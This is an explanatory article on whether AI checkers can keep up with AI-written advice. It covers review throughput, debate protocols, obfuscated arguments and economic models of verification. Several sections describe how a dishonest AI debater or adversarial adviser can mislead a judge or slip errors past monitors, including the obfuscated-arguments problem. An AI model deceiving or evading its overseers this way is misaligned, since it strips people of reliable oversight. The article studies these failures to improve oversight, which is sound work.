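# Whether AI-assisted checking can keep pace with AI-generated advice

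## What checking AI advice involves and what keeping pace means

AI-assisted checking is the use of AI models and other programs to judge work that AI models have produced. It is meant to address a gap in speed. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a market analysis or a block of code in minutes, but a person may need hours to find out whether the draft is right. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, but an expert then took 109 minutes to review the result. With the time for that review included, along with the time to redo tasks where the expert's own work was at least as good as the model's, the speedup fell to between 1.12-fold and 1.39-fold. In *Counting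 the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same figures that the speedup cannot exceed about 3.6-fold, however good the model, as long as an expert reviews every output.

For this reason, some people propose letting AI do much of the reviewing too. Here, "adviser" means the model that produces the advice, "checker" means the model or program that judges it, and "human reviewer" means a person who checks it.

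### The parts of a piece of advice

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) includes a benchmark task, with a worked answer, that calls for a memo on whether a firm should enter a market. An Indian maker of car parts has INR 500 crore to invest (a crore is ten million) and wants 10% of the EU market within five years. A market report forecasts that the market will be worth about INR 43,500 crore in 2031, so the firm would need INR 4,350 crore in revenue. About 80% of sales go to carmakers, who commit to suppliers for long periods, and the other 20% go to the aftermarket (spare parts). A note in the client's spreadsheet restricts the firm to exporting. Through exports alone, it might win 15% of the aftermarket, or INR 1,300 crore, and at most another INR 1,750 crore from carmakers. The total of INR 3,050 crore is below the target, so the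 answer is no.

That short argument mixes several kinds of statement. The market report's figure and the export-only note are facts, and checking a fact means opening the source. The benchmark's quality reviewers confirm that a cited source exists, that it supports the exact claim rather than a similar one, and that the client allowed its use. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that even a correct citation can mislead, because the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The calculations are easier to check because a spreadsheet can redo them in a second, provided the inputs are right.

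The market's size in 2031 and the 15% share are forecasts. A reviewer can compare them with how fast other exporters gained market share, but must then wait to see whether they were right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines verification as measurement after the fact, within an acceptable delay. A client who must decide this quarter cannot wait five years for that measurement.

The claim that long contracts will keep an exporter out of the carmakers' business is a causal assumption. Checking it would take evidence from comparable firms or an actual attempt to sell. Such claims can take far more work to check than to make. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but would take years to test.

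The last part to check is a value weighting, which means asking the client what they want. The memo treats missing the 10% target as fatal, but a client who cared less about market share might be delighted with INR 1,300 crore of revenue.

The parts also depend on each other. An adviser that overlooks the export-only note can propose a factory or a joint venture, get its sums right, cite the market report correctly and still answer yes. Asthana and colleagues planted traps like this throughout their 70 tasks, and the three research agents they tested, which newer models have since overtaken, produced acceptable work 13% to 16% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the two best models met 87% to 88% of the criteria on instructors' checklists for business-school cases, but met every criterion on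 only about half the questions. A checker that samples a few claims from a flawed memo will usually find them sound.

### Kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a test, a program that runs the adviser's output or recomputes a figure and compares the result with an expected one. Tests cover only what somebody thought to write down. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) explains that a successful run in software shows that the existing tests pass, but does not show whether those tests suffice or whether the change does what people intended. A formal checker such as Lean mechanically confirms each step of a proof, but *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that a person must still confirm that the formal statement captures the intended problem. In the car-parts memo, tests can check the arithmetic, but there is almost nothing a formal checker could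 confirm.

Language models can attempt the rest. A scoring checker takes a question and an answer and outputs a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the answer is correct, with no explanation. Engineers usually build one by adding an output layer to a language model and training it to produce the score, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). A reasoning checker writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Its analyses differ from run to run, so an operator can generate several and average the scores. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) emphasizes that extra computing can therefore improve a reasoning checker's accuracy, which is not possible with a scoring checker.

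In their basic form, both kinds work only from the material someone supplies, so neither can discover the export-only note without the client's spreadsheet. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, an agent that opens files, runs code or searches the web to gather evidence before it decides. The paper argues that some verdicts need this because the deciding fact is in neither the text nor what the model learned in training.

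For example, Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, an agent that checks research reports. Suppose the claim is that the aftermarket makes up about 20% of EU car-parts sales. The agent first reads the whole report to establish which year and products the sentence refers to. It then writes several search queries, retrieves documents and summarises them. Because summaries drop details, it also asks narrower questions about each document, such as whether the figure includes tyres. If the evidence is still too thin and some budget remains, it searches again. Otherwise it gives its reasons and a verdict of supported, inconclusive or contradictory, treating the whole sentence as doubtful if any clause is.

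The middle verdict affects the workload. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a similar agent with the labels Right, Wrong and Unknown, which separate errors from claims the agent could not settle. Somebody has to deal with the unknowns, and if the human reviewer does, this takes up time the checker was supposed to save.

### What keeping pace means

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's automated code reviewer, Maja Trębacz set the goal that human ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. For advice in general, three conditions have to hold together. Throughput, the number of items checked in a given time, must match production. The cost of checking and its latency, the delay it adds before anyone can use the advice, must stay low enough that people do check. Leakage, the share of all advice produced that is wrong but passes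 every check, must stay tolerable. Any one of these is easy to achieve alone. For example, a reviewer who approves everything unread has high throughput but catches no wrong advice.

For throughput, *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines verification pressure as the rate at which claims arrive, times the effort needed to check each one, divided by the capacity for checking. When the pressure is above 1, some claims go unchecked. At 5, reviewers can check one in five. Automating part of the work raises the share that gets checked. In an illustration from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the remainder, so 60% gets done (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). That figure measures only capacity, not how many errors are in the unchecked 40%.

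In a post with the same title as the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that people will bypass a checker that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. OpenAI's team therefore let its code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false warnings. This raises the miss rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and lowers the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that it flags or rejects.

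### Forty memos a day

In an invented example, an AI adviser writes 40 memos a day, and 4 of them are wrong. A human reviewer can read 8 a day, which is fast (at GDPval's 109 minutes per review, one person would manage about four). Without an AI checker, the reviewer might pick 8 at random, which on average would catch 0.8 wrong memos and let 3.2 go out.

Now suppose a checker screens all 40 memos. It flags 3 of the 4 wrong ones (a 25% miss rate) and 5 of the 36 sound ones (a false alarm rate of about 14%). The reviewer has time to read all 8 flagged memos and stops the 3 wrong ones. The other wrong memo gets through, so leakage is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The reviewer's workload is the same as before, but more than a third of the memos they read are now wrong, up from a tenth.

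*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) models this arrangement mathematically as quick, noisy screening of many items followed by careful study of a few. In that model, even weak screening can greatly increase how much a reader learns from a fixed amount of reading. But the model measures only learning, so an unread item adds nothing, whereas a firm that acts on every memo can be harmed by each one it hasn't read.

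Then output doubles to 80 memos a day, with every rate unchanged. The checker flags 16, of which 6 are wrong and 10 are sound. The reviewer still reads only 8, so the backlog grows by 8 each day. Two wrong memos pass the checker daily. Leakage is still 2.5%, so a dashboard that tracked only leakage would show no problem, but after ten working days the backlog is 80 memos, which would take the reviewer another ten days to read. There will be pressure to release those memos. If the firm sends out the 8 unread ones each day, 3 of them will be wrong on average, and leakage will rise to 5 in 80, or 6.25%.

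Several changes could restore the balance, and some obvious ones do not.

| Change at 80 memos a day | Flagged | Left unread each day | Wrong memos passing the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Reviewer reads 16 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms fall from 10 to 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms fall to 1, misses to 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Adviser makes half as many errors | about 14 | about 6 | 1 |
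| Adviser makes no errors | about 11 | about 3 | 0 |

Doubling the reviewer's capacity, either by hiring or by having the checker attach evidence that halves the reading time, lets the reviewer keep up. Cutting the false alarm rate fivefold, from 14% to just under 3%, also works. To get back to one wrong memo a day, the miss rate has to halve and the false alarm rate has to fall tenfold. The last row shows that the reviewer cannot keep up even with a flawless adviser, because the checker still flags 14% of sound memos and there are now more of them. Making the checker less sensitive would clear the queue at once but let more wrong memos through. Alternatively, a second checker could screen the flagged memos, if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

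A checker can meet its targets for speed and cost by barely checking, but it then misses more errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written company briefs, some with a planted wrong figure, against official filings. The reviewer caught none of the errors when allowed no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another test, the adviser made errors in 30% of briefs, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the instructions gave the true rate.

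A firm also can't observe its leakage directly, because nobody reads the memos that pass. By a rule of thumb that Lijo applies, a firm would need about 300 consecutive audits without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passed memos are wrong. Those audits would take all of the reviewer's time for more than seven working weeks. Audits can also miss errors. In *DeepFact*, specialists with PhD-level training, working unaided on reports in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly. Checklists can miss errors too. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) caution in *FinancialAuditBench* that an audit document that meets all of its ten or so criteria may still contain errors that the criteria do not cover.

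The example applies best to software and mathematics, where a failing test or a broken proof can show within minutes that something is wrong. For the car-parts memo, nobody can fully count the checker's misses before 2031. When people dispute the aims, they may never agree on the count, because a miss rate has no firm meaning without agreement on which memos are wrong. Expert graders in GDPval agreed with each other on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time.

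The hopeful view is that finding a flaw takes less work than producing the advice. Trębacz and colleagues report that their code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. Checkers also improve as the models they run on improve, so growing output need not overwhelm them.

Celik and Al-Hashimi doubt that checking can keep pace in research, because a brief reply can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, and the AI that helps with checking also adds to the volume of material to check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated checks does not increase a reviewer's capacity to understand the work, and makes it easier to approve whatever passes them.

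## Theoretical arguments about whether checking is easier than producing

Puzzles are a simple example of checking taking less work than producing. Solving a hard Sudoku can mean trying many numbers and backtracking, but anyone can check a filled grid by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. The gap is wider for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but the person who multiplied them can tell in a split second whether someone else has recovered them.

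### Certificates and the conditions for easy checking

Computer scientists place problems like these in the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). For the question "Does this Sudoku have a solution?", the filled grid is the certificate. P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some certificates are quick to check but slow to find.

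The definition covers only "yes" answers. A filled grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but for Sudokus of arbitrary size there is no known proof of similar length that no solution exists. Similarly, in business advice, one supplier's quote proves that somebody can deliver within budget, but checking that no better supplier exists would require looking at all of them.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions for easy checking in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the result can be used to rank solutions by quality. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training depends on many quick, reliable checks.

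Many tasks do not meet the conditions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests makes each later check fast. That preparation is worthwhile when thousands of attempts use the same tests, but a firm that commissions one memo about one market would use them only once. If Wei is right, AI advisers will also improve fastest at tasks that were already easy to check, leaving human reviewers with the tasks that are harder to check.

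### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that citing NP as evidence that checking is easier than producing is nearly circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows at most that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

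Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a customer can refuse borderline work. If someone orders a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches tall, checking it would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer can send back any program that does not obviously halt. Other commenters proposed asking for a proof along with the program. Both policies turn a hard check into an easy one, but they reject sound work that is difficult to explain, which raises the false alarm rate.

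Wentworth answered that the real problem is an adversary who searches for whatever will fool the checker. On this view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every flaw. Christiano countered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. After looking at entries to a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, Christiano thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly if someone explained them. Wentworth was unconvinced, arguing that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hard to confirm.

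Both can be right, because proving that a memo has a flaw is often much easier than proving that it has none. If the car-parts memo proposed a factory, a checker could prove the flaw in a minute by pointing to the export-only note in the client's spreadsheet. There is no similarly short proof that a memo has no flaws, and leakage consists of the flaws that nobody pointed out. Christiano's argument is a good reason to have a second model look for errors, but a search that finds none does not prove that the memo is sound. The disagreement matters a good deal for delegation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if checking were generally easy, handing work to others would be viable in a deep and general sense.

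### What Rice's theorem rules out

Wentworth's halting example is a special case of Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program computes rather than how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Reporting the correct quarterly total is one such property.

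*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. If a perfect checker for this property existed, it could be used to determine whether any program X halts on a given input. One could write a new program that runs X on that input and then reports the correct total. This new program would have the property exactly when X halts, because if X runs forever, the new program never reports anything. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program halts.

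*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) points out that automated code review can therefore never come with a total guarantee. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that developers should build guarantees into a model's architecture, because no procedure can establish afterwards whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

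*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions, however, that the theorem does not rule out deciding particular cases. The theorem also does not apply to a checker that sometimes answers "unknown" or accepts only programs that come with a proof. It does not determine whether a checker can reduce its miss rate to 1% on the code a firm actually receives. It is even less relevant to a market memo, which is hard to check because facts about the world are missing, not because a computation might never end.

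### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A checker that argues with the adviser can save the human reviewer far more work than one that only reads the finished answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI models take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on the paper's claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

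"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the judge cannot tell whether somewhere else would be better. The other model, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to compare only two destinations and consider one fact about passports. The judge doesn't need a proof that no better option exists, as long as the opponent would find a better option if there were one. Each extra round widens the range of questions that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, the range becomes PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

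The judge can also settle a dispute about a very long calculation by checking one step. Suppose Alice reports the result of a million steps and Bob disputes it. Alice then states the intermediate result after step 500,000. If Bob disputes that too, the disputed step is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Alice next gives the result at the midpoint of that half. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after about 20 rounds only one is left for the judge to check.

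In another version, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to a wrong one. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for a computation of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation Bob picked, and 3 for its two inputs and output.

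These figures cover only the judge's work. Bob has to know the correct intermediate results, which may mean redoing the whole calculation. Both papers also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which is very different from a checker that uses a fraction of the adviser's computing power.

Irving and colleagues also worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear, and that many lines of evidence might not reduce to a single disputed point. When each step involves chance, as in a forecast, a debater can choose outcomes that are plausible individually but very improbable together. An adviser might combine five favourable assumptions, each with a one-in-three chance of coming true. A judge who inspects any one of them will find it reasonable, but if they are independent, all five will hold only once in 243 cases.

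*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debate protocols in which the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements can stay constant as the task grows. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, excludes a study as flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If her opponent, Bob, objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to 75%.

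This result has conditions too. Alice must write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and both models must predict human judgements accurately. The conclusion must not be too sensitive to small shifts in those judgements, because the number of judgements needed grows with the square of that sensitivity. The paper leaves open what happens when the judge answers some questions wrongly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a human-checkable version of an argument may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

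*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use, a person deciding whether to accept an answer often faces a single model, with no opponent to debate it and expose its mistakes. Even under the doubly-efficient protocol, people judge disputes only during training. Afterwards, users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, so they accept any error that Bob also misses.

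### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was flawed, though neither could find the flaw. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

In a simple example, the debate is about a number that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the dishonest debater insists that it is and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one of these is false. To identify a false claim in every round, the honest debater would have to factor the number. Otherwise, the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say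 the same about a long argument that is sound.

Random spot checks are unlikely to find a single fatal error in a long argument. In a hypothetical argument of 1,000 steps with one such error, 20 checks would find it only 2% of the time. If it took 100 wrong steps to overturn the conclusion, 20 checks would find at least one of them 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be supported by either kind of argument. An expert can have good reasons to be 90% confident in a conclusion but be unable to explain them step by step to a layperson.

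Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
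4. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

After the opening round, Alice scores by correctly predicting whether Bob's probability estimates are too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice cannot improve on those estimates, so she scores almost nothing for the obfuscated argument.

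An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not hinge on small errors. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its ten steps to be right, ρ is 10. Long mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, and the paper suggests leaving them to formal checkers such as Lean. (Three of its co-authors found an error in the original main theorem and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.)

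*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors would overturn it, or picks a subclaim at random to dispute. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support a conclusion, when fewer than half do, she has misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counted. Checking 16 of her counted papers at random finds an error about 99% of the time. If she claims only that 50 of 99 papers agree, a single error would flip the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out.

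Checking takes more debates when the papers' own claims also need breaking down. With ρ at 4 and five levels of subclaims, one debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie. Catching it could therefore take a thousand or so debates, which is far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level, but far more than the 20 rounds that sufficed when Bob knew where the error was. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box.

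In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but objected that the protocol does not solve the original examples. A judge could already avoid being misled by rejecting every suspicious argument. The difficulty was accepting the sound ones, and the new protocol still rejects those if they are unstable. Irving agreed that the paper should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem.

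In the same discussion, Irving explained that the two models need similar knowledge, since a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob could not rebut. The theory therefore gives a firm little reason to expect a cheap checker to work on an expensive adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which oversight, including debate, succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

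Proving that a good Bob exists also doesn't provide a way to obtain one. The 2025 proof constructs Bob's strategy from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, and its limit on Bob's computing grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that oversight research should centre on learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with the prover-estimator rules on tasks with checkable answers. The rewards followed the theory closely, but the incentives failed in practice.

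### Certificates in the car-parts memo

The cited passages and the spreadsheet serve as certificates for the memo's facts and sums. But the passage in the market report proves only that the memo quotes the forecast correctly, not that the forecast will come true. Nothing can certify that the adviser hasn't missed another rule like the export-only note. A second model can search the client's files for such a rule, and the reviewer can quickly confirm any it finds.

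The forecasts cannot be verified until 2031, but a reviewer can still test how much the conclusion depends on them. The answer would change from no to yes only if sales to carmakers reached INR 3,050 crore, 74% more than the memo's figure of 1,750 crore, so the conclusion can withstand a sizeable forecasting error. If the memo had put total export revenue at INR 4,300 crore, just short of the 4,350 crore target, a small error could have reversed the answer, and debate today could not settle the question.

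The causal claim, that long contracts keep exporters out of the carmakers' business, falls somewhere in between. If 12 of 18 comparable exporters had failed to win such contracts, a few misreported cases would not overturn the majority, so random checks would be worthwhile. But if all 18 cases came from one consultancy's database, a single fault in the database could invalidate them all. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* raises this problem for an earlier version of prover-estimator debate, which assumed that the evidence was independent, though nobody could verify this.

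Waiting for the outcome will not settle how to weigh the client's values either. A debate could help the client decide how much weight to give the 10% target by showing what keeping or dropping it would commit the firm to. But in all these protocols, the human's final judgement is the standard of correctness, so if two directors want different things from the investment, the winner may depend on which of them is judging.

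## Economic models of checking under cost and time pressure

Even when a check is possible, somebody has to pay for it and wait for the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the business-school researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models what happens when AI makes work much cheaper but people still have to check it.

### Two costs and the gap between them

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is what an AI agent needs to do the task. It equals the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computing grows. The cost to verify is:

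cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn from results whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A longer delay raises the cost of checking even if the expert reads for only an hour, because whoever approves the work remains responsible for any undiscovered error. A reviewer might finish the car-parts memo in an afternoon but would have to answer for its forecast until 2031. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some failures.

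A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its checking budget. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and the paper calls them the "runaway risk zone". The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. If those shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. If some of the checkable 40% are tasks that AI can't yet do affordably, more than 30% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone.

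Under these definitions, the share of tasks that AI can do affordably rises to 100% as computing power grows without limit. The share that people can afford to check does not depend on computing power, so it can stay the same. It can even shrink, because the model assumes that experts gain experience from routine work and simulated practice, and lose it at a constant rate. If automation halves the routine work that people do and nobody provides simulated practice, experience eventually halves too, and the cost to verify doubles.

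Hiring more experienced reviewers may not help either, because in one version of the model wages rise faster than experience. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience costs about 41% more per check, despite working faster.

These results depend on the core model's assumptions. The model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given, and assumes that automation displaces routine human work. Most importantly, human checking becomes the bottleneck because the basic formula does not include checking by AI.

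### Why cheap AI checks may not close the gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu then let firms use AI for checking. The cost to verify becomes the lesser of two amounts:

cost to verify = min(wage × feedback delay ÷ experience, ξ ÷ K)

The cost of an AI check rises with ξ, the amount of computation it requires, and falls with K, the available computing power. Suppose a firm pays an expert $200 for a check that would cost $400 with AI. If computing power grows fourfold, the AI check's cost falls to $100 and the firm switches to AI. With enough computing power, an AI check of any task fits within any budget, and the gap between advice and checking appears to close.

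The paper nevertheless calls AI-led verification an illusion, because the adviser and the checker may share blind spots. In an invented example, a firm produces 100 memos a week, and 10 of them are wrong. Human reviewers read every memo and catch 8 of the wrong ones, so 2% of the memos go out wrong. Output then grows to 1,000 memos a week, of which 100 are wrong, and an AI checker takes over. It also reads every memo, but it catches only 50 of the wrong ones because it makes many of the same mistakes as the adviser. The firm can still report that it checks everything, but 5% of its memos now go out wrong.

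The paper assumes, rather than derives, that shared errors are this serious. In its model, AI systems drift away from what people want at a rate proportional to the measurability gap, while human oversight pulls them back. When AI does the checking, a "correlation penalty" multiplies the drift by a number the paper assumes is much larger than 1. But AI checks would still help if they shrank the real gap by a larger factor than the penalty, and if they closed it completely, there would be no drift to multiply. With a penalty of 10, they would have to reduce a 40-point gap to less than 4 points, but with a penalty of 1.5, reducing it to 26 would be enough. Whether AI-led checking is an illusion therefore depends on how often real advisers and checkers make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

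The formula's two terms are also not comparable, because the human term includes the feedback delay and the AI term does not. More computing makes an AI verdict on the 2031 market forecast cheaper, but it cannot reveal the size of the market in 2031. For advice like this, the AI term covers the cost of a verdict but omits the risk that it is wrong.

Catalini, Hui and Wu are much more positive about AI that helps human reviewers. Tools that record and summarise what an agent did can shorten the feedback delay or let an expert check more in the same time, and in their model either change narrows the gap. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini compares such tools to a cockpit that draws a skilled pilot's attention to anomalies.

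In practice, the same checker can both assist a reviewer and replace one. In the 40-memo example, the checker helped the reviewer choose which 8 memos to read and replaced the reviewer for the other 32.

### Whether checking every item is a disadvantage

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that better checkers will be enough. Better generators let one person produce many more plausible papers at little extra cost, but somebody must still run an improved checker on each paper. Ma adds that checking a complex scientific claim is harder to do in parallel than generating one that looks plausible.

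An AI adviser has to run once for every memo, just as an AI checker does. Checks of separate memos can run at the same time on different machines, and the advances that make advice cheaper can make AI checks cheaper too. If a memo costs $1 to write and $0.50 to check, and both prices fall by 90%, a firm can afford ten times as many of each on the same budget. Checking falls behind only if its cost falls more slowly than the volume of advice grows.

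The ratio between the cost of generating an item and the cost of checking it matters more than the need to check each item. *NOVA* (2026) analyses a fixed budget that has to cover both generating and checking every candidate. If generating an item costs $1 and checking it costs $19, $1,000 pays for 50 items. Halving the generation cost raises the total to 51, while halving the checking cost raises it to 95.

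Ma's argument is stronger for work that people still have to do. Even if AI checks became free, a tenfold rise in output in the forty-memo example would leave the reviewer with 80 flagged memos a day instead of 8. To keep that number at 8, the checker could flag only 2% of memos, although 10% are wrong. The firm would have to let AI correct most of the errors without human review, or find an adviser that makes far fewer errors.

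Longer documents cause a similar problem. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models how much a reader learns when a document passes a check of only some of its claims. Suppose that half of all memos contain exactly one wrong claim and the rest contain none, and that a reviewer can check ten claims per memo without making mistakes. The chance that a memo has no errors rises from 50% to 67% if a 20-claim memo passes, but only to 53% if a 100-claim memo passes. An adviser that writes longer memos can therefore make each pass less informative, even if the number of memos stays the same.

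Ma also points out that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the same work. Prose obscures how claims depend on evidence and assumptions, so each reviewer, human or AI, has to work this out from the text. Ma proposes "blueprints", which record claims, evidence and assumptions as linked parts. The author does this once, and every later check takes less effort. If the car-parts memo linked its answer to the export-only note, no director would need to search the spreadsheet for that note. The directors could also share one checker's report, but then any mistakes in it would affect them all.

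### When cheap production changes what people submit

The calculations so far hold the quality of incoming work fixed, but producers may change what they submit when checking is weak. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal whose editor cannot directly observe how good each researcher is. Ambitious projects are harder for weaker researchers, so an ambitious paper is a sign of a strong researcher. AI makes this sign less reliable by making ambitious papers easier to produce. The editor can demand even broader papers, which take longer to review, or treat strong and weak researchers more alike.

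Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, making research cheaper never increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Volunteer reviewers can make the loss worse, because they offer less time when each hour of reviewing yields less verified knowledge. If 1% more reviewing time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, and the cost of reviewing grows with the square of the hours, this drop in reviewing time makes the loss a third larger. None of this happens if the editor can see the quality of research directly. Even when verified knowledge falls, the total benefit to society may rise because research costs less to produce.

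In the same model, better checking technology never reduces verified knowledge and can increase it. Achim gives automated checks of calculations, code and formal proofs as examples. These checks free experts to judge whether the work is new and important, and reviewers may offer more time because they can get more done in each hour. The model assumes that the tools save time without making reviews less reliable, so it leaves out shared errors.

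*AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) finds that accuracy matters more than speed. In its model, overloaded reviewers make noisier judgements, which gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance. More authors then submit weak papers, which adds to the reviewers' load. Once nearly everyone submits, even doubling the reviewers' capacity does not reverse the collapse, but roughly halving the noise in their judgements can. Liu and Tan conclude that AI-assisted reviewing is necessary because they see no other scalable way to improve accuracy.

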